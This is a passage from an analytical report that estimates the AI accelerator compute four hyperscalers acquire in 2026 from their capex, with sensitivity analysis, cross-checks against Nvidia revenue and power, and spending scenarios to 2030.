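- **Chip:** a B300 counts as 2.53 H100e, so at $15,000 per H100e it costs about $38,000.
- **Other IT equipment:** Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion of IT hardware per gigawatt works out to $55,000 per GB200 GPU. The chip is $32,000 of that, which leaves $23,000.
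- **Building and power:** Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* puts the power draw of a GB300 rack at 132–140 kilowatts, or about 1.89 kilowatts per GPU. At $14 billion per gigawatt, that is about $26,400.

The sum is about $87,400 per GPU, or $34,500 per H100e. Dividing $144.5 billion by $34,500 gives 4.2 million H100e, 8% fewer than the 4.5 million in the table.

Both methods put IT equipment at 70% of the cost, so the gap comes from the chip's share of the equipment budget. In the full-cost version, the chip accounts for $38,000 of the $61,000 AI equipment cost, or 62%. The long form uses 67%, from Bernstein's cost breakdown. This relative difference of 8% is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure, so the central value doesn't need to change.

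The two methods agree almost exactly for Meta, at 3.3 million H100e. This is partly luck, because Meta's long form uses a lower IT share (65%), which offsets the higher chip share.

The full-cost method also overstates this year's chip purchases when a company is building ahead for next year's.

### One input at a time

Each row of the next table shows the effect of varying one input across its range while holding the others at their central values. The rows are ordered from the widest effect to the narrowest.

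| Input | Range | H100e brought into service, million | Change from 15.9 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, as in-service share of purchases | 63–94% | 12.0–18.0 | −24% to +13% |
| Nvidia price per H100e | $19,000–12,000 | 13.5–18.6 | −15% to +17% |
| Accelerators' share of IT equipment | 41–58% or 50–64%, by company | 13.4–18.2 | −16% to +14% |
| AI's share of IT equipment (part of the row above) | 75–95% | 14.0–17.7 | −12% to +12% |
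| IT equipment's share of data center spending | 58–75%, by company | 14.4–17.6 | −9% to +11% |
| In-house price per H100e | $7,000–4,300 (Alphabet), $9,000–4,500 (Amazon) | 14.7–17.3 | −7% to +9% |
| In-house share of accelerator spending | 30–50% (Alphabet), 5–25% (Amazon) | 14.8–16.9 | −7% to +7% |
| Capex | $690–770 billion | 15.0–16.7 | −5% to +5% |
| Data centers' share of capex | 65–76% (Amazon), 90–98% (Alphabet, Meta) | 15.0–16.3 | −5% to +3% |

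The ranking depends partly on how finely the inputs are split. The three shares of spending together range from 26% to 37% of capex, which moves the total by −19% to +17%. If they were treated as a single input, they would tie with the delay for the largest effect.

**Delay.** The low end assumes a lag of two quarters while purchases grow 2.5-fold a year, but recent evidence suggests a shorter lag. Hyperscalers brought Nvidia's Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell needed, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). A one-month lag would put 93–95% of the year's purchases into service, and a two-month lag 86–91%, both above the central 83%. That month may not include server assembly or any wait for a finished building, so the worked example keeps its lag of one quarter, but the true share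 is more likely to be above 83% than below it.

The delay drops out of a forecast of purchases. For chips bought, the spending shares and Nvidia's price are the largest uncertainties.

**Nvidia price.** Rubin is the most likely reason the price would be near the low end. Tom's Hardware reports that Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to charge hyperscalers $55,000 per Rubin GPU. At that price, Rubin would cost $15,000 per H100e, as in the example, if its 8-bit rating is 3.7 H100e, about 1.45 times Blackwell's. If its rating is twice Blackwell's, the price falls to $10,900 per H100e. Nvidia advertises that Rubin can train models with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell. That claim is about training, not peak ratings, but a rating four times Blackwell's would mean $5,400 per H100e.

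Rubin is only about 14% of Nvidia's revenue for the year, which limits the effect. If the other 86% of spending still bought compute at $15,000, the average would be $14,300 with the twofold rating. With the fourfold rating it would be $12,000, the bottom of the example's range.

The spread is wider for forecasts that start from rack prices. A source told Tom's Hardware that suppliers were quoting $5–7 million for a Rubin rack. Morgan Stanley's figure is $7.8 million and Bernstein's is $9.1 million, according to Zafar in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*.

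**Capex** ranks low only because it is late in the year and the companies have already reported three quarters. I/O Fund (2026) calculates that big technology companies' spending exceeded early forecasts by about 25% in 2024 and 62% in 2025. A 62% error would change the answer more than any row in the table. In a 2027 forecast made today, capex would therefore probably rank near the top.

### What a 10% cheaper chip buys

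The price rows hold accelerator spending fixed, which is only one of two reasonable assumptions. Suppose Nvidia's price falls by 10%, from $15,000 to $13,500 per H100e. For Microsoft:

- **With accelerator spending fixed at $68 billion**, it buys 5.0 million H100e instead of 4.5 million. That is 11% more, because 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11.
- **With AI capex fixed at $144.5 billion**, the full cost falls by the same $1,500, from $34,500 to $33,000. Microsoft buys 4.4 million H100e instead of 4.2 million, or about 4.5% more.

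In the second case, most of the saving goes to the servers, buildings and power that the extra chips need. A forecaster who lowers the price of accelerators but keeps their share of capex the same is assuming the first case, perhaps unintentionally.

The first case suits a company that still has room in its finished buildings, since it can immediately spend the saving on more chips. The second suits a company short of space or power, and it also suits almost any forecast that covers several years.

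If capex is held fixed, the four-company total varies only from about 14.7 to 16.9 million H100e across the full range of Nvidia prices, less than half the spread in the table. Nvidia's price would then rank below IT equipment's share of spending in its effect on the total.

If only Nvidia cuts its prices, the four companies' total compute also rises by a smaller percentage than Microsoft's, because 31% of the total comes from in-house chips. With accelerator spending fixed, a 10% cut raises the total by 7.7%.

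### How to combine the uncertainties

The simplest way to get a range is to set every input to its worst value and then every input to its best:

| H100e brought into service, million | All inputs low | Central | All inputs high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.3 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| Alphabet | 2.4 | 5.8 | 11.3 |
| Meta | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Microsoft | 1.8 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| Total | 6.8 | 15.9 | 30.1 |

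This range is too wide. If each of six independent inputs had a 5% chance of being as bad as its low value, the chance of all six being that bad at once would be about 1 in 64 million.

The square-root rule from the section on spending shares gives a narrower range for independent inputs. With the three shares combined into one input, the downside is:

**√(24² + 19² + 15² + 7² + 7² + 5²) ≈ 36%**

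The terms in the sum are the delay, the spending shares, Nvidia's price, the in-house price, the in-house share and capex. The same sum gives 30% for the upside.

Some inputs are correlated, and ignoring the correlations usually makes the range too narrow. The largest correlation is between the four companies' estimates, which all share one assumption about ordinary servers. The 19% in the formula already reflects this. Treating the companies' errors as independent would shrink it to 10%, because a high estimate for one company would often cancel a low estimate for another.

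The prices of Nvidia's chips and in-house chips also tend to rise together in a memory shortage, because both use the same type of memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, across chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Zafar reports that Bernstein expects the newest generation of this memory to reach $53 per gigabyte in 2027, and expects Nvidia to pass the cost on to customers.

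To account for a link between two inputs, a forecaster adds a term under the square root equal to twice their correlation times the product of their effects. Correlation runs from 0 for unrelated inputs to 1 for inputs that always move together. The worked example assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two prices, which is a judgment. On the downside, the extra term is 2 × 0.5 × 15 × 7 = 105, which raises the combined error from 36% to 37%.

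| Method | H100e brought into service, million |
|---|---|
| Every input at its low or high value | 6.8–30.1 |
| Square-root rule with the links | 10–21 |
| Square-root rule with every input and company independent | 10.8–20.1 |

The worked example uses the middle row, which gives **15.9 million H100e brought into service in 2026, with a range of 10–21 million**. That is about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP/s, with a range of 2.0–4.2 × 10²². Without the delay, the same method gives **19.1 million H100e bought, with a range of 14–25 million**. These are approximate 90% ranges if each input's range is also a 90% range, but several of the input ranges rest on judgment.

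However, a higher chip price also raises accelerators' share of spending, which partly offsets the price's effect, so the true range may be a little narrower than 10–21 million. The square-root rule could include this as a negative correlation, but there is little evidence on how large it should be.

### A simulation recipe

A simulation replaces the square-root rule with thousands of random trials. It handles lopsided ranges, such as the one for the delay, better than the rule does, and it makes links between the inputs easy to include. A spreadsheet is enough for this simulation.

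Several steps use a lognormal distribution, which suits prices because it never goes below zero and makes doubling and halving equally likely. For a 90% range from L to H, the logarithm of the input is normally distributed with mean (ln L + ln H) ÷ 2 and standard deviation (ln H − ln L) ÷ 3.29.

1. **Capex.** Draw the total from a normal distribution with a mean of $730 billion and a standard deviation of $24 billion. Scale all four companies by the same factor.
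2. **Spending shares.** Draw one multiplier from a lognormal distribution with a 90% range of 0.81–1.18. Apply it to all four accelerator budgets, which keeps the companies' errors linked.
3. **Nvidia price.** Draw a standard normal number, z₁. Use it to pick a price from a lognormal distribution with a 90% range of $12,000–19,000.
4. **In-house prices.** Draw a second standard normal number, z₂, and calculate 0.5 × z₁ + 0.87 × z₂. Use the result to pick from lognormal distributions with 90% ranges of $4,300–7,000 for Alphabet and $4,500–9,000 for Amazon. This gives the in-house prices a correlation of 0.5 with Nvidia's on the logarithmic scale.
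5. **In-house share.** Draw from triangular distributions, which have a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum: 30%, 40% and 50% for Alphabet, and 5%, 15% and 25% for Amazon.
6. **Delay.** Draw the lag from a triangular distribution of 0.4, 1 and 2 quarters, and the annual growth factor G from a uniform distribution between 1.8 and 2.5. The in-service share is G^(−lag ÷ 4).
7. **Result.** Convert each company's budget as in the main table and add the results. Repeat 10,000 times and sort the totals. The 500th and the 9,500th mark the 90% range.

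The 10–21 million range above comes from the square-root rule, not from these random draws. Running the recipe with 0.5 in step 4 and then with 0 shows how much the price link matters. Drawing a separate multiplier for each company in step 2 shows how much the link between companies matters.

A simulated range reflects only the uncertainties included in the simulation. Epoch AI ran 10,000 draws for CoreWeave's fleet at the end of 2025 and got a 90% range of 758,000–805,000 H100e. As a check, it applied the ratio of compute to power at Stargate Abilene to CoreWeave's reported capacity, which gave 734,000 H100e. That falls below the range, which suggests that the range is too narrow, although the two estimates differ by only 6% and Epoch AI reasonably treats them as consistent.

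### Common mistakes

Most errors in these conversions leave a visible sign. The effects below come from the worked example where it has the numbers.

| Mistake | Effect | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing all capex by the chip price | About three times too many H100e | No money is left for buildings, power or servers |
| Dividing an accelerator budget by a rack price | About half as many Rubin GPUs | The price is $108,000 per GPU instead of $55,000 |
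| Using a rack price that leaves out memory | 16% too many racks | The quote is well below others for the same rack |
| Treating all capex as data center spending | 11% too high | Amazon's data center budget equals its whole capex |
| Using Nvidia's price for TPUs | Alphabet falls from 7.0 to 4.1 million H100e | Alphabet buys less compute than Microsoft |
| Averaging chip prices by dollars spent | Alphabet falls to 5.5 million H100e | Converting each chip type separately gives a higher total |
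| Using a sparse 4-bit rating for new chips | About four times too high for Blackwell | One Blackwell GPU counts as 10 H100e instead of 2.5 |
| Adding a tenant's commitment to its landlord's capex | Up to double for the shared site, or more | The same site appears under two companies |
| Reading a change in lease accounting as a spending cut | 8% too low for Microsoft in July | Guidance falls but the company says its plans are unchanged |
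| Counting a late delivery twice | Too low | The forecast uses reduced guidance and a longer lag for the same delay |
| Counting purchases as compute in service | 20% too high | Chips delivered in December count toward the December total |
| Reporting a year's additions as the total stock | Alphabet has 7 million H100e instead of 12 million | The company seems to start the year with no chips |

The third row leaves out memory, which can be easy to miss. Morgan Stanley estimates that a Rubin rack would cost about $6.7 million instead of $7.8 million if the hyperscaler bought memory modules directly, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Rack Priced at $7.8 Million, Double That of Blackwell* (2026). The hyperscaler's capex would still include the memory, so a forecaster who uses the lower rack price has to add memory as a separate cost.

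## Check the result against chip sales and electric power

Nvidia's revenue suggests that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are buying about 13 million H100e in 2026, well below the worked example's 19.1 million. Tests based on electric power and world chip sales are less precise and fit either figure. The gap most likely comes from the share of capex that goes to accelerators.

### Nvidia's revenue against capex

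Nvidia splits its data center revenue into two groups. The first is hyperscale, which it defines as public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. The second covers neoclouds, industrial firms and other businesses. An automated summary of Nvidia's filing, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), lists $60.1 billion for hyperscale and $47.5 billion for the second group in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. These add up to the $107.6 billion of data center revenue in Nvidia's own release.

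The four companies' capex from July to September was $210 billion, so the raw ratio is 29%. It needs four corrections:

- **Months.** Nvidia's quarter began on July 27, 26 days after the hyperscalers' quarter. NVIDIA reported $48.7 billion of hyperscale revenue for the previous quarter. Combining 26 days of that quarter with 66 days of the latest one gives $57.5 billion for July to September.
- **Oracle.** Nvidia's hyperscale group includes Oracle, but the $210 billion does not. Epoch AI's estimate that Oracle buys 7–8% of Nvidia's AI chips implies about $8 billion.
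- **A reclassified company.** In mid-2026 Nvidia moved one unnamed company into the hyperscale group and revised earlier quarters to match. The revision added $5.2 billion to the quarter that ended in April.
- **Networking.** The worked example's accelerator budget excludes networking. In the April quarter, NVIDIA had $60.4 billion of compute revenue and $14.8 billion of networking revenue, so compute was 80% of the total.

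| Step | Nvidia revenue, $ billion | Share of $210 billion capex |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale revenue as reported | 60.1 | 29% |
| Shift to July–September | 57.5 | 27% |
| Subtract Oracle | 49.5 | 24% |
| Subtract the reclassified company | 44.5 | 21% |
| Remove networking | 36 | 17% |

The reclassified company is probably SpaceX. Benzinga (2026) reports that the analyst Gene Munster reached this conclusion and estimated SpaceX's share of Nvidia's July-quarter revenue at about 5%, or $4.8 billion. The revisions total about $29 billion from early 2024 to April 2026. After removing networking, that would buy about 1.4 million H100e at Epoch AI's prices, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of SpaceX's fleet in mid-2026. However, Munster estimated SpaceX's share of Nvidia's April-quarter revenue at only about 3%, half of what the revision shows.

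In the worked example, Nvidia accelerators account for 27% of the year's capex, or $199 billion. At that share, spending on them from July to September would be $57 billion, about 60% more than the $36 billion in the table. The gap is not due to one unusual quarter, since the same calculation for January to September gives a share of 17.5%.

Adding in-house chips does not close the gap either. In the worked example, TPUs and Trainium chips account for another 4.5% of capex. Together with Nvidia's 17%, this gives an accelerator share of about 21.5%, below the example's range of 26–37%. AMD's chips, which Meta and Microsoft also buy, would raise the share slightly.

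Payment delays probably make the gap wider. Customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion on July 26, about 60 days of sales. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta record capex when they pay, so some of their July–September spending was for chips that Nvidia sold in the spring, when its revenue was lower.

The chip price cannot explain the gap because both sides of the comparison are in dollars. Total capex is also an unlikely cause. NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) cites expectations of nearly $800 billion of capex by the top five hyperscalers in 2026. Adding Oracle's $50 billion to the example's $730 billion gives $780 billion.

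The remaining possible source of error is the accelerator share, especially the assumption that 85% of IT equipment is for AI. If that assumption were the only error, the true figure would be about 53%. Several smaller errors are more plausible. For example, higher memory prices may have raised spending on ordinary servers, and Amazon's estimate already looked too high.

The August call gives another reason to doubt the Amazon estimate. Nvidia said that AWS would deploy an additional 2 million GPUs over eight quarters, an average of 250,000 a quarter. At the example's price of about $38,000 each, these would cost $9.5 billion a quarter, but the example's shares imply that Amazon spent about $16 billion on Nvidia accelerators from July to September. The comparison is loose because Amazon may also be receiving GPUs from earlier orders.

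### Epoch AI's test on Microsoft and Meta

Epoch AI ran a similar test for 2025 on Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia for AI chips. It estimated each company's Nvidia spending from its capex and expressed the result as a share of Nvidia's data center revenue.

| Share of Nvidia's data center revenue | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Average of analysts' estimates, through 2024 | 21% | 11% |
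| Epoch AI's capex model, 2025 | 18% | 11% |
| Epoch AI's final estimate, 2025 | 21% | about 13% |
| Capex model compared with final estimate | −14% | −15% |

Nvidia's data center revenue was $193.7 billion in its fiscal 2026, which covers nearly the same period as calendar 2025. The differences are about $6 billion for Microsoft and $4 billion for Meta.

Agreement within 15% suggests that capex can give a useful estimate of Nvidia spending for companies that buy few other accelerators. It doesn't test the price per H100e or show that the method works for Amazon or Alphabet, whose large in-house chip programs make their capex harder to interpret.

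The agreement for Meta is weaker evidence because capex influenced the final estimate. Epoch AI calculated that if Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11%, Nvidia's share of Meta's capex would have fallen in 2025. That seemed wrong for a company whose spending was growing so quickly, so Epoch AI raised the estimate to about 13%. Microsoft's 21% depends less on capex, but it is based on analysts' estimates for 2024, carried forward a year.

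Nvidia's later figures partly support the lower results. Under the categories Nvidia used before the reclassification, its hyperscale group made up 54.5% of data center revenue in fiscal 2026. Epoch AI's usual 2025 shares for the five hyperscalers add up to about 59.5%. Replacing its final estimates for Microsoft and Meta with the capex model's results lowers the sum to 54.5%.

The exact match is a coincidence, because Epoch AI also lowered all its shares for the last quarter, and Nvidia's group may not be exactly the same five companies. The two groups are probably similar, though, because Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* put hyperscalers at "slightly over 50%" of data center revenue for the quarter to January 2026, and the series before reclassification gives 54%.

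### Power and H100e per megawatt

A third test replaces chip prices with electric power:

**new H100e = AI data center capex ÷ cost per gigawatt × H100e per megawatt × 1,000**

The cost and the chip density must use the same measure of power, which here is IT power. In the worked example, data centers account for $654 billion of the four companies' capex, and 85% of that, or $556 billion, is for AI. Epoch AI's cost estimate converts to $39 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so that pays for about 14.3 gigawatts.

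CoreWeave's guidance supports this cost. The company planned to spend $30–35 billion in 2026 and add roughly 850 megawatts, which works out to $35–41 billion per gigawatt. The match is rough because some of the money pays for capacity that opens in 2027.

The number of H100e per megawatt depends on the chip. Dividing a chip's H100e rating by its share of IT power gives these figures:

| Chip or site | IT power per chip, watts | H100e per megawatt |
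|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,472 | 679 |
| B200 | 2,080 | 1,216 |
| B300 | 2,258 | 1,120 |
| TPUv7 | about 1,700 | about 1,350 |
| Stargate Abilene, March 2026 | – | 864 |

The Abilene figure comes from Epoch AI's estimate of 510,000 H100e and 590 megawatts of IT power. The campus uses Blackwell chips, so its density should be close to the B200's 1,216 H100e per megawatt. At that density, 590 megawatts would support 717,000 H100e.

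One possible explanation is that 590 megawatts is the power of the whole facility, including cooling and electrical losses. Dividing by Epoch AI's ratio of 1.4 gives 421 megawatts of IT power, enough for 512,000 H100e at the B200's density, which is almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate. But Epoch AI labels the figure as IT power. Another possible explanation is that the site had power for racks that were not yet installed.

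Epoch AI compared CoreWeave's fleet with the 864 figure, but the comparison doesn't confirm the figure for Blackwell sites. About half of CoreWeave's GPUs were older Hopper chips, which deliver fewer H100e per megawatt.

With the explanation unsettled, a forecaster should carry both figures. The 14.3 gigawatts would hold:

- 12.3 million H100e at Abilene's density.
- 16.0 million at the B300's.
- 17.3 million at the B200's.

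These results assume only Nvidia hardware, so they are best compared with an all-Nvidia version of the worked example. At $15,000 per H100e, the example's $232 billion accelerator budget would buy 15.5 million H100e, within 3% of the B300 result.

This agreement supports the example's chip price and its estimate of how much of an AI data center's cost goes to chips. But the test uses the same capex and 85% AI share, so it can't detect an error in either. Since the revenue test failed and this one passed, the missing money probably went to ordinary servers or to buildings for later years.

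If this test fails, the measure of power is the first thing to check. Epoch AI's sales database lists the rated power of the chips alone, which is roughly half of what a whole data center draws. Dividing a site's total power by a chip's rated power would therefore give about twice as many chips as the site can run.

### World chip sales and ownership

Epoch AI's sales data provide a check on the final H100e total. The database counts chips that are delivered and ready to install, so the right comparison is with the 19.1 million H100e bought, not the 15.9 million brought into service.

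Buyers worldwide added roughly 10 million H100e in 2025. If additions grew 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with the trend since 2024, they would reach 25 million. The four companies' 19.1 million would be 76% of that, while a four-company total of 13 million would be 52%.

The higher share looks implausible, given that Epoch AI attributes 71% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 to all five hyperscalers together. Since then, Nvidia's sales to other customers have grown faster. Hyperscale companies' share of its data center revenue fell from 69% in the October quarter of 2025 to 56% a year later. Both figures include the reclassified company.

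But the 10 million comes from a world total of "more than 15 million", which is a minimum. Epoch AI also estimates that SpaceX's AI division owned about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, around 3% of Nvidia's AI chip sales since 2022. That implies Nvidia alone has sold about 18 million H100e since then.

If the world total was 21 million after tripling during 2025, additions would have been 14 million in 2025 and 35 million in 2026. The worked example's 19.1 million would be 55% of the 2026 additions. 13 million would be only 37%, which would mean an unusually steep fall in the companies' share.

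This test therefore can't show which of the two estimates is better. It can reveal only large errors, because most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. If a forecast passes the revenue test but implies an impossible share of world sales, the first things to check are the price per H100e and the chips' ratings.

### The method applied to 2025

A back-test applies the method to a year whose results are already known. The inputs for 2025 differ from those for 2026 in three ways:

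- AWS accounted for 68% of Amazon's additions to property and equipment, instead of 73%.
- Short-lived assets were about half of Microsoft's capex, instead of 70%. This uses the split for one quarter for the whole year.
- In-house spending was about $12.5 billion at Alphabet and $4.4 billion at Amazon.

The comparison uses Epoch AI's shares of Nvidia's data center revenue, of which compute made up about 84% that year.

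| 2025, $ billion | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | 128 | 90 | 72 | 110 | 400 |
| Accelerators, from the method | 28.3 | 27.8 | 25.3 | 31.4 | 112.8 |
| Nvidia accelerators, from the method | 23.9 | 15.3 | 25.3 | 31.4 | 95.9 |
| Nvidia compute revenue, from Epoch AI's shares | 14.6 | 14.6 | 21.2 | 34.2 | 84.6 |
| Difference | +63% | +5% | +20% | −8% | +13% |

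The total is 13% too high. If Nvidia's hyperscale series before reclassification, minus Oracle, replaces Epoch AI's shares, the overestimate is 25%.

Amazon accounts for most of the error. The method would be about right if Amazon had bought 15% of Nvidia's data center products instead of 9%, but Epoch AI considers 15% unlikely. Amazon's data center share comes from its filings, but the 65% share for IT equipment and the 50% share for accelerators come from other companies or from engineering estimates, so those two inputs are more suspect.

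The results for Alphabet and Meta can be checked against Epoch AI's estimates of how many H100e each company owns. If each company's stock of chips tripled during 2025, as the world's did, two thirds of its stock at the end of the year was new, or 3.3 million H100e for Alphabet and 1.5 million for Meta. The capital spending method gives 3.6 million and 1.8 million, assuming prices of $14,000 per H100e for Nvidia's chips and $5,000 for TPUs. Epoch AI's estimates also rely on Nvidia's revenue, so the comparison mainly tests the assumed prices.

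A forecaster in early 2025 would have had only the companies' guidance, which turned out to be about 16% below what they spent. That error and the 13% overestimate would have partly offset each other, leaving the result about 5% too low. A forecast can look accurate because two errors cancel, so testing each step as well as the total is worthwhile.

The method did much worse in 2026 because its estimate of Nvidia's share of capex rose from 24% to 27%, while the share implied by Nvidia's revenue fell from about 20% to 17%. This is partly because higher memory and storage prices caused some of the rise in Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets, and the method did not adjust for them.

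### A corrected estimate for 2026

Nvidia's revenue provides a more direct estimate of what the four companies bought:

- **Nvidia:** 17% of $730 billion is $124 billion. This is revenue rather than spending on bare chips, so the matching price is Epoch AI's $17,100 per H100e for the B300. The result is 7.3 million H100e.
- **In-house chips:** the worked example's 5.8 million H100e stays the same. Broadcom's TPU deliveries in the second and third quarters suggest that it may even be low.
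- **Total:** **13.1 million H100e bought, with a range of 10–16 million**. With the 83% service factor, **10.9 million enter service, with a range of 7–14 million**.

The ranges use the same price and delay uncertainties as before. The corrected estimate deserves more weight than the original because it replaces three uncertain spending shares with reported sales. It still depends on estimates of purchases by Oracle and the reclassified company. The world sales test suggests the true figure may be in the upper half of the range.

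The correction raises total capex per H100e bought from about $38,000 to $56,000. For a year without Nvidia results, a forecaster can start from the higher figure or multiply the long form's answer by about 0.7. Nvidia's 2026 revenue can no longer independently check a forecast adjusted this way, but its later results can. Nvidia's next quarter has an extra week, according to TechPowerUp, so comparing it with a normal quarter of capex requires reducing its revenue by about 7%.

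## Extend the projection to 2030

Capital spending guidance rarely reaches beyond a year, so a forecast to 2030 needs other sources for future spending and prices. In the scenarios below, the compute that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft own grows from about 26 million H100e at the end of 2026 to between 110 and 280 million at the end of 2030. Most of that range comes from differences in assumed spending. Chip prices matter less than you would expect from their long-run trend, because servers, buildings and power equipment don't get cheaper at the same rate.

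### What companies and analysts expect

The companies' statements about 2027 have so far been mostly qualitative. In October 2026, Amazon said it expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than in 2026, and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend about $1 trillion in total that year.

A widely quoted figure of $1.3 trillion for six companies, the usual four plus Oracle and SpaceX, comes from S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026). It is the rating agency's own projection, not an average of analysts' forecasts. I/O Fund lists analysts' consensus estimates for each of the four companies in 2027, and Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives consensus estimates through 2030. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*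 (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce for nine companies, four of them Chinese.

| Forecast | Companies | 2026, $ billion | 2027, $ billion | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, from I/O Fund | 4 | 732.5 | 934.5 | 28% |
| Consensus, from Vanguard | Probably 5 | 777 | about 1,100 | about 42% |
| S&P Global Ratings | 6 | – | over 1,300 | – |
| TrendForce, from EconoTimes | 9 | 957 | over 1,500 | about 60% |

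The growth rates are easier to compare than the totals because each forecast covers a different group of companies. But some of the growth reflects higher prices. In October TrendForce raised its 2027 growth forecast from 50% to 60%. According to 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026), the main reasons were higher system prices, component shortages and suppliers' demands for payment in advance. On a base of $957 billion, the extra ten percentage points come to about $96 billion, little of which would buy additional compute.

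The consensus is nearly flat after 2027. Vanguard's figures are $1.2 trillion for 2028, $1.1 trillion for 2029 and $1.2 trillion for 2030. Its totals are $1.1 trillion for 2021–2025 and $5.4 trillion for 2026–2030. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports closely matching totals for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which spent $1.1 trillion in the past five years and which analysts expect to spend $5.3 trillion more by 2030. The two sources therefore probably describe the same five companies. S&P Global Ratings also generally assumes that capex growth will moderate from 2028.

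Forecasts this far ahead have a poor record. The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* describes an S&P forecast from earlier in 2026 that five companies' spending would not reach $1 trillion until 2029. By late August, the forecast was $1.3 trillion by 2027. Adding SpaceX to the group probably explains only part of the change.

### Limits from cash flow and borrowing

Operating cash flow is the money a company's business brings in before it invests. Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' operating cash flow was growing by about 23% a year, while their cash capex was growing by 70%. On those trends, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

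Some companies reached that point sooner than their trends implied. Fitzgerald reports that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon each spent more than they brought in during the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's dates were early 2027 for Alphabet and the third quarter of 2027 for Meta. Alphabet's shortfall was partly temporary, since it included a European Commission fine and inventory for TPU sales. The four companies together still had $62 billion left over from the previous 12 months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

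Borrowing has filled part of the gap. FactSet (2026) calculates that new debt rose from 9% of the five hyperscalers' capex in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the 12 months to mid-2026. Alphabet also raised $84.75 billion by selling shares in June. S&P Global considers the shift from cash to debt the main risk of the boom, because it is happening before the investments have proved profitable. S&P Global Ratings expects all six companies in its analysis to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029.

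The table compares four spending paths with the cash available, which is the four companies' operating cash flow. We assume this equals their $730 billion of capex in 2026 and then grows by 23% a year. That gives $5.0 trillion from 2027 through 2030.

| Path | 2027, $ billion | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total | Capex minus cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 730 | 730 | 730 | 730 | 2,920 | −2,110 |
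| Consensus | 1,030 | 1,130 | 1,030 | 1,130 | 4,320 | −710 |
| Growth | 1,170 | 1,440 | 1,770 | 2,170 | 6,550 | +1,520 |
| 70% a year | 1,240 | 2,110 | 3,590 | 6,100 | 13,040 | +8,000 |

The flat path could also represent a rise in 2027 followed by a fall, as in earlier investment booms. The consensus path applies Vanguard's growth rates to the four companies, which would then need about $160 billion of outside money in 2027 and 2028. After that, their cash flow would exceed their capex.

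In the growth path, capex grows 60% in 2027, TrendForce's figure, and then 23% a year, in line with cash flow. Outside money would have to cover 23% of that capex, less than the recent 32%, although the companies also need cash for dividends and share buybacks. They can therefore afford this path if lenders stay willing, but it leaves little room for a disappointing year.

The scenarios leave out the 70% path because it would need outside money for 61% of capex. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts $1 trillion a year of AI capex at almost 1% of gross world product. On the 70% path, four companies would spend $6.1 trillion in the final year, nearly 6% of today's gross world product.

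### How fast performance per dollar has improved

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rose 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36–66%) across the AI chips that buyers worldwide acquired from 2023 to 2025. These figures are adjusted for inflation, but capex forecasts usually aren't. The comparable rate without that adjustment is 45% a year.

Epoch AI found that the improvement was uneven, with growth of only 6% a year until mid-2024 and roughly a doubling each year after that, as buyers switched to Blackwell. Fitting a trend to either period alone would give a very different answer for 2030.

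A longer comparison gives almost the same average rate. After adjusting for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, but performs about 200 times as well. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold in nine years, or by a factor of 1.49 per year.

These rates apply only to chips. They also include changes in what companies buy, since a shift from Nvidia GPUs to cheaper TPUs raises the average even if prices stay the same.

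### Gains from shorter number formats

Epoch AI's series counts bit-operations, so a chip that runs twice as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit scores the same in both formats. If the series counted operations alone, the 37-fold gain per dollar from the P100 to the GB300 would look about four times as large, or roughly 150-fold, because the P100's shortest floating-point format was 16-bit and the GB300's is 4-bit.

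The correction doesn't remove every gain from shorter formats. The GB300's 4-bit speed is three times its 8-bit speed, so even with half the bits per operation, it scores 1.5 times as high in bit-operations as in H100e. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026) rates the B300 at about 3.8 times the H100, which is the 8-bit ratio of 2.53 multiplied by this 1.5. In Epoch AI's series, the GB300 offers 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar, but the gain is only about 1.5 times in H100e.

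Since the worked example counts H100e, its price path should use gains at a fixed precision:

| Measure | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Bit-operations per dollar, all AI chips bought, 2023–2025 | 1.49 |
| Bit-operations per dollar, P100 to GB300 | 1.49 |
| 8-bit speed per dollar, H100 in 2023 to B300 in 2025 | 1.32 |
| 16-bit speed per dollar, Epoch AI's older GPU data | 1.35 |
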